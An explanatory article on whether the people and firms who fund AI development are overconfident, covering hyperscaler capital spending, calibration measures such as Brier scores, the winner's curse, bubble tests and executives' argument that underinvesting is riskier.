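# Overconfidence and Calibration Among the People Who Fund AI

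## Who funds AI and how calibration is measured

AI development is expensive, and funders spend most of the money years before they know what it will earn. They include venture capitalists, the managers of large technology companies, shareholders, lenders, sovereign wealth funds and governments. All of them act on forecasts, such as that a start-up will find customers, that businesses will rent a data centre's computing power in 2030, or that a borrower will repay. Psychologists and economists who study judgement can measure how good such forecasts are. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A forecaster is overconfident if they are more certain than their accuracy justifies, or if they expect better results than they get.

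People disagree about whether AI's funders are overconfident. Some critics think the funders are paying for returns that will never come. Others think the spending is sound, or even too small. A third group agrees that the funders are overconfident but welcomes it, because bold investors pay for infrastructure and experiments that cautious ones would refuse to fund. The question matters beyond the investors' own wealth because their money affects how fast AI develops, in which directions, and perhaps how much care developers take. No published study seems to have collected AI funders' probabilities in advance and scored them afterwards, so most of the argument relies on indirect evidence from funders' public actions and statements, and from the forecasting records of similar people in other fields.

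### The funders and what they must forecast

Venture capital firms buy shares in young private companies. Most of their money comes from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families, who commit it for about ten years and let the firm choose the companies. The firm has to forecast both which start-ups will succeed and how big the successes will be, because venture returns are skewed, with most investments losing money and a few paying many times their cost. The firm's own investors have to judge which venture capitalists choose well.

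The most widely used count of AI funding comes from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI companies, which includes both venture capital and private equity, at $344.7 billion in 2025, up 127.5% from 2024. American companies received $285.9 billion of it. A few deals account for much of the total. Of 5,505 funding rounds, 28 exceeded $1 billion, and OpenAI's $40 billion round equals about 12% of the year's private investment. Stanford HAI also gives a broader figure of $581.7 billion, but $214.4 billion of that is mergers and acquisitions, which largely pay existing owners for their shares and fund little new work.

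Bigger sums come from the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. They record this spending as capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates from company results that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their published spending plans for 2026 total $720–740 billion.

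For years these companies could pay for such projects out of the profits of older businesses, but this is less and less true. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in, less what it spends on property and equipment. The four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months fell by 70% in a year, to $62.4 billion. The table sets Fitzgerald's capex figures beside each company's free cash flow. Amazon (2026) published its own figure. Alphabet's comes from Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026), Meta's from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and Microsoft's from 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

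| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capex, 2026 | Latest free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over twelve months |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | positive |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion in the quarter |

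Not all of this is AI spending. Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), though the company attributes most of its recent increase to AI. Working from the supply side, Goldman Sachs estimated AI-related capital spending at about $765 billion in 2026, rising to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. Wang and Chen (2026) cite this estimate in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, their review of whether AI is a financial bubble.

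A hyperscaler has to forecast how much computing power customers will want, what they will pay for it, and how long the equipment will stay useful. How far ahead it must forecast depends on what it buys. About 65% of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company generally expects to last six years, and 35% went on data centres, with expected lives of seven to 40 years. Alphabet's quarterly filing also lists $1.08 trillion of contractual commitments, some running past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Microsoft has shifted towards short-lived assets, mainly processors. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said they made up about three-quarters of the latest quarter's capex, as 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, reported; a year earlier the share was about half. A company that buys mostly chips can stop buying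 if demand disappoints, so accurate forecasts for the next few years matter more to it than accurate forecasts for the 2040s.

Shareholders own the hyperscalers, but their forecast is harder to observe. A share price depends on expected future profits, so a buyer profits by forecasting more accurately than the market, and good news that everyone expected adds little to the price. In October 2026 Amazon's cloud division reported its fastest growth in nearly five years, but the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading because overall results were below analysts' expectations and investors worried about the cash going into AI. Shareholders also have limited control over the spending. Meta plans to issue a new class of non-voting stock in January 2027, which would let it pay for investment and acquisitions with shares without changing the existing voting structure.

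Lenders, and investors who finance buildings for a hyperscaler to rent, earn a fixed return at best, so they need to know whether the borrower or tenant will pay. Meta has agreed to fund 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Others have to finance the remaining $33 billion or so, and their returns depend far more on Meta paying its rent than on AI transforming the economy.

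States also invest in AI, and they want more than financial return. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in Stargate, a venture that announced plans to put between $100 billion and $500 billion into American data centres by 2029. In China, much state money passes through government guidance funds, which seek profits but also serve official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investment in Chinese AI was only $12.4 billion in 2025, so comparing only private figures understates China's investment. Direct public spending elsewhere is small. The United States government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, about 7% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone. European governments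 awarded about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same period, by Stanford HAI's count. Governments' forecasts are the hardest to score, because a government that pays for national security or scientific prestige may be satisfied with an investment that a pension fund would call a failure.

Adding these flows together can count the same money twice. AI developers spend heavily on rented cloud capacity, so a dollar that a venture fund gives to a start-up can become a hyperscaler's revenue and then part of its capex.

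### Calibration, discrimination and three kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is measured over a set of forecasts. If an investor gives a start-up a 30% chance of success and it fails, that one case doesn't show whether 30% was right. Checking requires counting the successes among all the start-ups to which the investor gave about 30%. Discrimination is a separate skill, the ability to rank more likely outcomes above less likely ones. An investor whose probabilities are all double what they should be may still put the companies most likely to succeed at the top of the list.

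The word "overconfidence" covers several errors, and much of the confusion in the field comes from treating them as one. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), sorted the research into three kinds:

- *Overestimation* is expecting a better outcome or performance than occurs. A student who believes she answered five quiz questions correctly, and got three, has overestimated.
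- *Overplacement* is wrongly believing oneself better than others, as when a student thinks hers is the best score in the class and half the class did better.
- *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's beliefs are correct. It shows in ranges that miss the truth too often.

All three have counterparts in AI funding. A data-centre owner who expects $10 billion of revenue and receives $6 billion has overestimated. Overplacement can show up before the results are in. Suppose the backers of five rival AI developers each give their own company a 50% chance of leading the market. Only one can lead, so the five probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 250%. The backers are overconfident as a group, though we can't tell from the total which of them is wrong.

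The three errors need not go together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own performance and yet believe they are worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate themselves and believe they are better. Their explanation requires no vanity. People have imperfect information about how well they have done, so a sensible estimate is a weighted average of what they expected beforehand and what they have since observed:

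estimated score = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × observed signal

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the signal gets noisier. Suppose a student expected five correct answers, but the quiz was so hard that everyone got three. She has some sense of how badly it went, so she might guess four for herself. She knows less about her classmates, so her guess for them stays nearer to five. She has overestimated her score and ranked herself below the others, even though she reasoned correctly. The same could happen to an investor who enters a field that turns out to be harder than anyone had reason to think. Some measured overestimation therefore comes from careful people who lack information. Overprecision is more persistent. Some ways of asking the question reduce it, but Moore and Healy report that these variations did not turn it into underprecision.

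Researchers rely on two main tests. In the first, forecasters give probabilities for events, and the researcher compares those probabilities with how often the events happened. The usual summary is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

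The second test suits quantities such as revenue or a stock index. The forecaster gives an 80% range, with a 10% chance that the truth falls below the low figure and a 10% chance that it falls above the high one. Over many such ranges, about 80% should contain the truth, but people usually do much worse. In the laboratory studies that Moore and Healy review, ranges that were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so less than half the time. If the truth lands above the range about as often as below it, the forecaster is too precise but not too optimistic. If the truth lands below the range in nearly all the misses, the forecaster has also overestimated.

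Most company guidance is unsuitable for this test. Meta plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, but it gave no probability for that range, and it largely controls its own spending. Its fourth-quarter revenue forecast of $73–76 billion is more suitable because revenue depends on customers' decisions, but Meta didn't say how sure it was of that range either.

### Fifty start-ups: a worked example

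Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 50 start-ups and gives each a 40% chance of success. Eight succeed, which is 16%.

The squared gap is (1 − 0.40)², or 0.36, for each success and (0 − 0.40)², or 0.16, for each failure. The squared gaps for the eight successes and 42 failures add up to 9.6, and dividing by 50 gives a Brier score of 0.192. Someone who said 16% for every start-up would have scored 0.134. The difference, about 0.058, is the square of the gap between 40% and 16%. It comes entirely from bad calibration, since neither forecaster tried to tell the start-ups apart.

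Bad luck is unlikely to explain this result. If each start-up really had a 40% chance of success, and their fates were independent, eight or fewer would succeed in about 2 of every 10,000 such portfolios. But a single product from a large developer, or a drop in the supply of capital, could make many AI start-ups fail at once, in which case the 50 outcomes would provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones. Small portfolios provide little evidence even when outcomes are independent. An investor who correctly estimates a 40% chance will still see five failures in a row about 8% of the time.

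A second investor gives ten of the same 50 companies an 80% chance of success and the other forty a 30% chance, which also averages 40%. Five of her ten favourites succeed, and so do three of the other forty. She is as overconfident on average as the first investor, and her Brier score of 0.164 is worse than that of the person who gave every company a 16% chance. She is still the one to hire, because her favourites succeed much more often than the rest, while the person with the better score has no idea which companies to choose. If someone corrected her probabilities to 50% and 7.5%, her score would fall to 0.106, the best of all.

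If each success returns ten times the stake, the first investor's eight winners bring back $80 million on an outlay of $50 million. He expected twenty winners and $200 million, so he was badly overconfident, but he still made a profit. His return of 1.6 times the outlay over ten years is only about 4.8% a year before fees. If each success had returned five times the stake, he would have lost $10 million with the same forecasts and the same eight winners.

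The same error, which a venture fund can survive, would ruin a lender. If the $50 million had been lent at a total of 10% interest and only the eight successful companies repaid, the lender would recover $8.8 million. The cost of overconfidence therefore depends heavily on how the investment pays out.

If a success returns ten times the stake, an investor breaks even when one start-up in ten succeeds. A perfectly calibrated investor who gives a company a 16% chance of success should therefore fund it, even while expecting it to fail. This means that neither backing a probable failure nor having many failed start-ups proves overconfidence. Making money doesn't prove calibration either, as the first investor's profit shows. To judge calibration, an outside observer needs the investor's probabilities or a proxy for them.

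Moore and Healy warn that questions about single yes-or-no items mix overestimation with overprecision, because being too sure of success on one item is the same as expecting too much of it. Asking about the whole set is one way to separate them. The first investor might expect twenty successes, with an 80% range of 15 to 25. The true number, eight, is far below that range, so he was too optimistic and, on this evidence, too sure of himself. If he had given a range of 5 to 35, he would have been just as optimistic but would have acknowledged his uncertainty. An investor who gave the wider range would presumably stake less on the forecast and keep more cash in reserve.

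### Belief, public statement and incentive

Outsiders rarely learn a funder's probabilities. They see what funders say and what they do, and neither is a clean record of belief.

Executives speak to people whose money they want. In October 2026 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, projected that revenue at the company's cloud division would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Anyone will be able to check that projection, which makes it better than most such statements. But Jassy did not say how likely it was, so he could have been 95% sure or 55% sure. Meta told investors that its AI agent, Muse, would be highly profitable if computing efficiency kept improving quickly for a few more years, which it called "highly likely". That phrase expresses a probability, but listeners can attach very different numbers to it. In Meta's (2026) results, Mark Zuckerberg said that "our investments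 are paying off". He gave no quantity or date, so hardly any outcome could contradict him.

A failed public projection does not show that the speaker believed it. A chief executive with a sober private view may still present the hopeful case to support the share price, recruit engineers or discourage a rival. Training in forecasting would not fix that lack of candour. Overconfidence and lack of candour can also occur together, since people who repeat a hopeful story often enough may come to believe it.

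Actions are somewhat better evidence, because they cost money. Someone who invests their own money for profit in a start-up that would return ten times the stake presumably thinks the chance of success is above 10%. This gives a minimum for their belief but doesn't show how far above 10% it is. A lender who stands to receive $1.10 for every dollar lent, and nothing if the borrower fails, must think repayment is at least 91% likely, so loans reveal more about belief than venture investments do.

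When people invest other people's money, the investment doesn't reliably show even that they expect it to pay off. Venture firms commonly charge about 2% of the fund each year and take 20% of any profit. On a $1 billion fund, the yearly fee is $20 million however the start-ups perform, and the firm shares in gains while its clients bear nearly all the losses. A partner might fund a company they privately think is a poor bet, because a firm that leaves its cash uninvested will struggle to raise its next fund. Similarly, a public company manager who fears losing the market to a competitor may build a data centre as insurance, without thinking it will probably earn back its cost.

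Market prices combine the beliefs of many people with money at stake, but they are hard to interpret. A price can be high because buyers expect large profits, accept a low return for the risk, or hope to sell to someone else at a higher price. Wang and Chen propose measuring the gap between an asset's price and an estimate of its value from future cash flows. They concede that a large gap does not prove a bubble, since the estimate may leave out something real, such as the chance to enter markets that do not yet exist. The economist Eugene Fama made the general point that any test of whether a price is wrong also tests the model used to calculate the right one. A high AI stock price alone therefore cannot show whether investors are overconfident or the analyst's model undervalues the stock.

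## The case that AI's funders are overconfident

Many of the economists and investors who think AI is overfunded accept that the technology is valuable but object to how much funders are paying for it. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, thinks AI companies' revenues cannot keep paying for both new infrastructure and returns to shareholders (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*). He compares AI with the internet 25 years ago, when investors were right about the economic potential "but many still lost lots of money". On this view, funders could judge the technology correctly and still overestimate their own profits.

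In *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, Peck (2026) puts AI spending at an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, a bigger share than railways, canals, electrification, highways or telecoms took. The market research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to raise their capital spending from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

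### How much revenue the spending requires

A data centre pays for itself if its revenue covers its running costs, the loss of value as buildings and equipment age, and a return on the money invested. Wang and Chen write this as a condition for each year:

AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ *L* + operating costs + *r* × *K*

Here *L* is the useful life of the infrastructure in years, *K* is the capital invested and *r* is the yearly return investors require.

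Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, based on the midpoint of their combined range. Some of that has nothing to do with AI, so the result of this calculation will be somewhat too high. If all four divide their spending as Alphabet does, about $475 billion goes on servers and networking equipment and $255 billion on data-centre buildings. Suppose the equipment lasts six years, as Alphabet expects, the buildings last 20, and investors require a 10% annual return.

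One way to account for both the loss of value and the return is to treat the spending as a loan repaid in equal yearly instalments over the life of each asset. At 10% interest, the instalments come to $109 billion a year for the equipment and $30 billion for the buildings, a total of $139 billion. If electricity, staff and other running costs take half of revenue, the companies need revenue of twice that, about $278 billion a year, to break even on their 2026 spending alone.

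If the equipment lasts only three years, its instalments rise to $191 billion and the required revenue to $442 billion. The required revenue also depends heavily on the margin, which here means the share of revenue left after running costs.

| Margin after running costs | Yearly revenue needed if chips last six years | Yearly revenue needed if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $463 billion | $736 billion |
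| 50% | $278 billion | $442 billion |
| 70% | $199 billion | $315 billion |

The companies plan to keep spending after 2026. If they spent $730 billion every year and their chips lasted six years, then after six years they would be running six years' worth of equipment, and at a 50% margin they would need about $1.7 trillion of revenue a year. If the chips lasted three years, they would need slightly less, about $1.5 trillion, but would have to earn it with half as much equipment. To run as much equipment as in the six-year case, they would have to double their spending on it, and would then need about $2.65 trillion a year.

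This is why sceptics argue so much about how long chips last. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis, accused hyperscalers of overestimating how long their chips will last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation, the yearly loss of value that a company deducts from its profits, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. A chip can still work after three years but earn too little, because newer chips do more computing for the same electricity and push rental prices down. But customers will keep renting old chips if computing power stays scarce.

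A sceptic quoted by The Daily Upside made another common claim, that depreciation was twice revenue but revenue would have to grow about tenfold to cover it. Both figures can be right if only about a fifth of revenue is left after running costs.

Most published estimates of the required revenue are higher than $1.7 trillion, because they allow for spending to grow or apply a stricter standard. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes a Columbia Business School model that assumes nearly $9 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032, after accounting for projects that developers cancel or shrink. The required revenue of $3.55 trillion a year is about 40 cents per dollar invested, close to the 38 cents calculated above for six-year chips and a 50% margin.

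The consultancy Bain & Company estimates that AI will need to generate $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031, when Bain expects spending to be near $1.5 trillion a year, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse*. That is four dollars of revenue for every dollar of yearly investment, much more than is needed to break even on each year's purchases. McGeever (2026), in *You Won’t Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In*, reports that Bain expects uses it can identify today to bring in only $1.2–1.8 trillion. The other $4.2 trillion or more would have to come from new products, robots and autonomous systems.

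Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, converts a revenue requirement of $2.5 trillion a year into jobs. Meeting it would take the work of 25 million jobs if AI companies keep $100,000 of the value of each job as revenue, or 250 million jobs if they keep $10,000. If competition forces AI companies to pass most of the savings on to customers, AI could transform the economy and still disappoint its funders.

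These figures show how much revenue funders must expect if they are investing for profit, and the sceptics find that amount implausible. The figures are not forecasts of what AI will earn. The argument is weaker against a hyperscaler that builds partly to protect itself against its rivals.

### Why unbiased investors can still overpay

Prices can be too high even when investors as a group are neither optimistic nor pessimistic. One reason is the winner's curse, which the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described in 1971 to explain why oil companies earned so little on drilling rights they had won at auction.

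Suppose ten investors estimate the value of a company worth $100 billion. Their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of $30 billion. The highest of the ten estimates will average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about $146 billion. If the most optimistic investor buys at that valuation, they overpay by about $46 billion on average. They avoid overpaying only if all ten estimates are at or below $100 billion, which happens about one time in a thousand.

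Competition makes the problem worse. With fifty investors, the highest estimate averages about $167 billion. Better information reduces it, so if the standard deviation of the estimates is $10 billion, the highest of ten averages only $115 billion. Experienced bidders know that winning means everyone else thought the company was worth less, so they bid well below their own estimates. Bidders who don't make this correction trust their estimates too much, even if those estimates aren't biased upwards.

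An investor who thinks an unlisted AI company is overpriced can refuse to buy, but usually can't short its shares, that is, borrow and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less. Pessimists therefore have little influence on the price.

But a very large funding round usually needs several investors. If the company in the example needs five of the ten, it must set a price that the fifth most optimistic will accept, and that investor's estimate averages only about $104 billion. The winner's curse should therefore be strongest when one investor can fund a whole round. Investors also read the same accounts and watch one another, so their errors are not independent. Shared errors bring the highest estimate closer to the average, but they may also make the average badly wrong.

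A private company's headline valuation can overstate its value. It is the price new investors paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares. But new investors often get the right to be paid first if the company is sold cheaply, which makes their shares worth more than ordinary ones. Wang and Chen warn that such terms make private valuations hard to compare, so some of the apparent overpayment may not be real.

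In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003), José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong gave a different explanation, which does involve overconfidence. In their model, two groups of traders, who cannot sell short, see the same information about a company's future dividends, but each group trusts a different part of it too much. The groups disagree when those parts conflict, so a share's owner may get a chance to sell it to the other group later, if that group becomes more optimistic. Traders pay extra for this chance, so the share's price can exceed what even its owner thinks the dividends are worth.

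In a simplified version, both groups value a share at $100 today. Next year one group will value it at $120 and the other at $80, and each group is equally likely to be the higher one. Each group therefore expects its own valuation to average $100. But whoever owns the share next year can sell it to the group that values it at $120. If that group has enough money to buy all the shares, and ignoring interest, the share is worth $120 today. The average valuation stays at $100, so the extra $20 comes entirely from the expected disagreement and the ban on betting against the share. The traders in this model are overprecise without being optimistic.

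The model suits listed companies better than private ones, since private shareholders often need permission to sell. A public listing makes trading easier and also brings short sellers, published accounts and a daily price. After a listing, early investors and employees often have to wait months before selling, and borrowing shares to sell short can be expensive while few are available. Wang and Chen cite work by Ofek and Richardson, who attributed much of the rise and fall of internet stocks to disagreement among investors and limits on short selling. The assumption that nobody can bet against the price is much less realistic for Alphabet or Nvidia, whose shares are plentiful and easy to borrow.

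Optimists can also borrow to increase their influence. The Bank of England (July 2026) said that leveraged share funds, which borrow to multiply gains and losses, have grown but are still small compared with ordinary funds. Their holders are mainly retail investors.

A large listing can affect other companies' share prices too. SpaceX, which also builds AI data centres, went public in June 2026. Most of the Magnificent Seven (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) had peaked around the start of June and were still falling in mid-July, when UnHerd (2026) asked whether SpaceX had punctured a bubble. The timing suggests a link, but many other things could explain a single fall in share prices.

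### Circular financing and the Bank of England's warning

Financing is circular when a supplier gives money to a customer, who then spends it on the supplier's products. Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced such a deal in November 2025. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. If both invest the full amount, their investments will equal half of Anthropic's purchase.

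Suppliers have long helped customers pay, and this isn't necessarily a problem. Microsoft and Nvidia receive shares in return, and the arrangement does no harm if Anthropic's own customers pay enough to cover its computing bill. But outside investors risk counting the same evidence twice. Microsoft's cloud sales, Nvidia's chip sales and Anthropic's valuation can look like three separate signs of strong demand, but all three depend partly on the suppliers' willingness to invest. Wang and Chen expect the risk of a bubble to rise when companies justify AI capex by demand from customers whose revenue depends on someone else's AI capex.

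Some complicated arrangements are not circular. For example, the outside financiers of Meta's leased data centres are not lending Meta money to buy the financiers' products.

In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The committee said the rapid growth of this financing is deepening links across the global financial system, making stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another. It also reported repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings and uncertainty about how much of the investment will turn into profit.

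The Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts the total potential exposure of six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, at just over $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this figure combines existing debt with leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and does not represent a loss. A year earlier, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had described American share valuations as close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble.

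The Bank is warning about how losses would spread, not about whether funders expect too much. The committee also credits AI investment with supporting global growth and says the British financial system has been resilient. Still, opaque financing makes overconfidence more likely. Ten lenders may each think a default is improbable without knowing that their borrowers all depend on the same few customers.

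### What formal bubble tests find

Economists have tried to detect bubbles from the pattern of prices alone. The usual tests estimate how strongly today's price depends on yesterday's:

today's price = *μ* + *δ* × yesterday's price + effects of recent changes + noise

If *δ* equals 1, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate. If *δ* is above 1, rises tend to lead to bigger rises, and economists call the price explosive. The tests repeat the estimate over many periods to find when explosive growth began and ended.

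*Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) found bubbles from December 2022 to January 2025 in the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, and in every Magnificent Seven stock except Apple. A follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), again reported clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

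Sarkar and Wells (2026) get different results in *Is There an AI Bubble?*. They argue that an older test wrongly classifies large price swings as explosive growth. That test signalled bubbles in 11 of the 12 technology and chip companies they examined for 2022–2026. Their own test, which allows for changing volatility, signalled bubbles in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole. Their threshold would produce a false alarm in roughly one case in ten, so one of the six could easily be a mistake.

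Sarkar and Wells's results for Nvidia show that a "bubble" in this sense may mean little for investors. They date the bubble from November 2023 to September 2024. But the shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, so an investor who bought during the supposed bubble could have sold at a profit after it had "collapsed". The test detected the end of explosive growth, but no lasting crash followed.

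A more basic problem is that a useful new technology can itself make prices explosive. If investors learn that AI will raise profits faster and faster for several years, share prices should accelerate even without speculation. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with a technology boom and no bubble. The standard bubble test should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so in 93% to 100% of the simulations, depending on the measure of price.

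Chen and colleagues then estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with productivity, investment in information technology and patents from 2006 to 2019, and used that relationship to predict its level from 2020 to 2025. The actual index was about 17% below the prediction on average, and the gap showed no explosive growth. This may be weak evidence against overconfidence because, in their estimates, a 1% rise in technology investment goes with a rise of about 2.1% in the predicted index. If overconfident companies build too many data centres, the prediction rises and the index looks cheaper. They acknowledge this weakness and do not claim to have ruled out speculation.

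Chen and colleagues found no Nasdaq bubble in 2020–2025 even when they used the standard test, on monthly data going back to 1975, so their adjustment does not explain why they disagree with Basele and colleagues. The result evidently depends a good deal on which years and data a researcher chooses.

All these tests require a long series of market prices, so they cannot cover private AI developers. Wang and Chen expect bubbles to be most likely among highly valued private developers, AI applications with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and less likely among profitable infrastructure companies. Sarkar and Wells found the clearest signs of bubbles among chipmakers, but they could not test private companies.

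Even a reliable bubble test would not measure calibration, since overconfidence is only one possible cause of a high price. Comparing prices with earnings doesn't show whether prices are too high, because the right ratio depends on future growth. The Daily Upside noted that the Nasdaq 100 had traded at 60 times expected earnings in 2000, against 32 when it made the comparison, but 32 would still be too high if the expected earnings never came. Wang and Chen also cite research by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that past sharp rises in the share prices of whole industries made a crash more likely but did not reliably lead to lower average returns. An investor who buys into a boom may therefore be taking a serious risk without being wrong about the average outcome.

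## The case that the spending is a sound bet, or still too small

Many defenders of AI spending argue that it is worth the risk, without claiming that it will probably pay off. Executives at the hyperscalers say that building too little would cost them more than building too much, which can be true even if some of their data centres end up idle. Some investors and forecasters go further and say that market prices still reflect expectations for AI that are far too low.

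### The cost of spending too little

In July 2024 a Barclays analyst asked Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, about returns if the industry overbuilt. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Sherwood News. Alphabet's capital spending that quarter was $13 billion, the NZ Herald reported, about a fourth of its latest figure.

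Mark Zuckerberg made the same argument in September 2025, after Meta had committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and operations through 2028. He accepted that AI might be in a bubble and said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). He feared that Meta would build too slowly and miss the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

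Executives have repeated the argument as the sums have grown. Zuckerberg defended the spending again in an August 2026 essay, which the Washington Examiner described in *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026). In October, Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said of computing capacity, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, 2026).

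A simple calculation shows why this can make sense. Suppose a company would waste $200 billion if it overbuilt, and might lose a business worth $1 trillion if it didn't build. Building pays if

chance of losing the business × $1 trillion > $200 billion

which is true when the chance is above 20%. The threshold changes if the company can recover some of the money, or if spending would only partly protect the business.

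| Money wasted | Value of the business at risk | Share of the danger that spending removes | Spending pays if the chance of loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $1 trillion | all | 20% |
| $400 billion | $1 trillion | all | 40% |
| $600 billion | $1 trillion | all | 60% |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | all | 10% |
| $200 billion | $2 trillion | all | 10% |
| $200 billion | $400 billion | all | 50% |
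| $200 billion | $1 trillion | half | 40% |

A manager who puts the chance of loss at 25% should build, even though she thinks the business would probably be safe without the spending. The threshold falls to about 17% if the new data centres would earn back their cost whenever the danger was real, because the company would then waste the $200 billion only when there was no danger. Heavy spending is therefore poor evidence that managers feel sure of success.

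The calculation assumes the company can survive being wrong. Alphabet can probably absorb a very large loss, but an AI developer that depends on new investment may not be able to. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why his company was more cautious. If he bought computing power expecting revenue to grow tenfold a year, and it grew only fivefold or the growth came a year late, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

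### Objections and replies

The $1 trillion is also a forecast, and a manager who is modest about the chance of losing a business can still be badly wrong about what it is worth. If the true value is $400 billion, the same spending is justified only if the chance of loss is at least 50%, so at 25% she should not build. The journalist John Cassidy wrote in the New Yorker that the optimistic story assumes American companies will dominate AI and customers will keep paying high prices for their best models. Cheap rivals that do nearly as well could undermine both assumptions.

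*The AI Spending Boom Could Come At A Huge Cost* (International Business Times, 2026) reports on a study that forecasts $3.6 trillion in revenue for data-centre owners through 2030. The owners would need $8.5 trillion to earn the return the study assumes.

Another difficulty is that several companies may be counting on winning the same $1 trillion market. If four equally matched companies each spend $200 billion to win it, each has a 25% chance and the bet is profitable on average. With six companies, each has about a 17% chance, and together they spend $1.2 trillion on a prize worth $1 trillion. Each could still believe that its own chance was above the 20% needed to break even, which would be overplacement.

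Executives can reply that they are mostly protecting different businesses. Google's search engine, Amazon's cloud and Meta's social networks could all survive, so their managers need not be counting on the same gains. This reply is weaker if the danger to each company is falling behind the others, because their extra spending would then partly cancel out.

A company can also use this argument to justify almost any sum. Suppose the first $100 billion cuts the chance of losing the $1 trillion business from 30% to 10%, and another $100 billion cuts it to 5%. The first $100 billion reduces the expected loss by $200 billion, but the second reduces it by only $50 billion, which is less than it costs. A manager who asks only whether the company should invest heavily in AI will approve both, because the combined $200 billion reduces the expected loss by $250 billion.

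Such a manager is also hard to prove wrong afterwards. She can credit the spending if the business survives, and say the company spent too little if it fails. She could make her claim testable by stating how much each further $100 billion should reduce the danger, and what evidence would persuade her to stop.

Defenders also say that the company won't waste all the money if it overbuilds. In his 2024 answer, Pichai said Alphabet would find other uses for surplus infrastructure. If half of the $200 billion is recoverable, the threshold falls from 20% to 10%. Buildings and power connections should keep their value better than chips, which age even when idle. Resale is less reliable than reuse, because if one hyperscaler has too many chips, the others may too.

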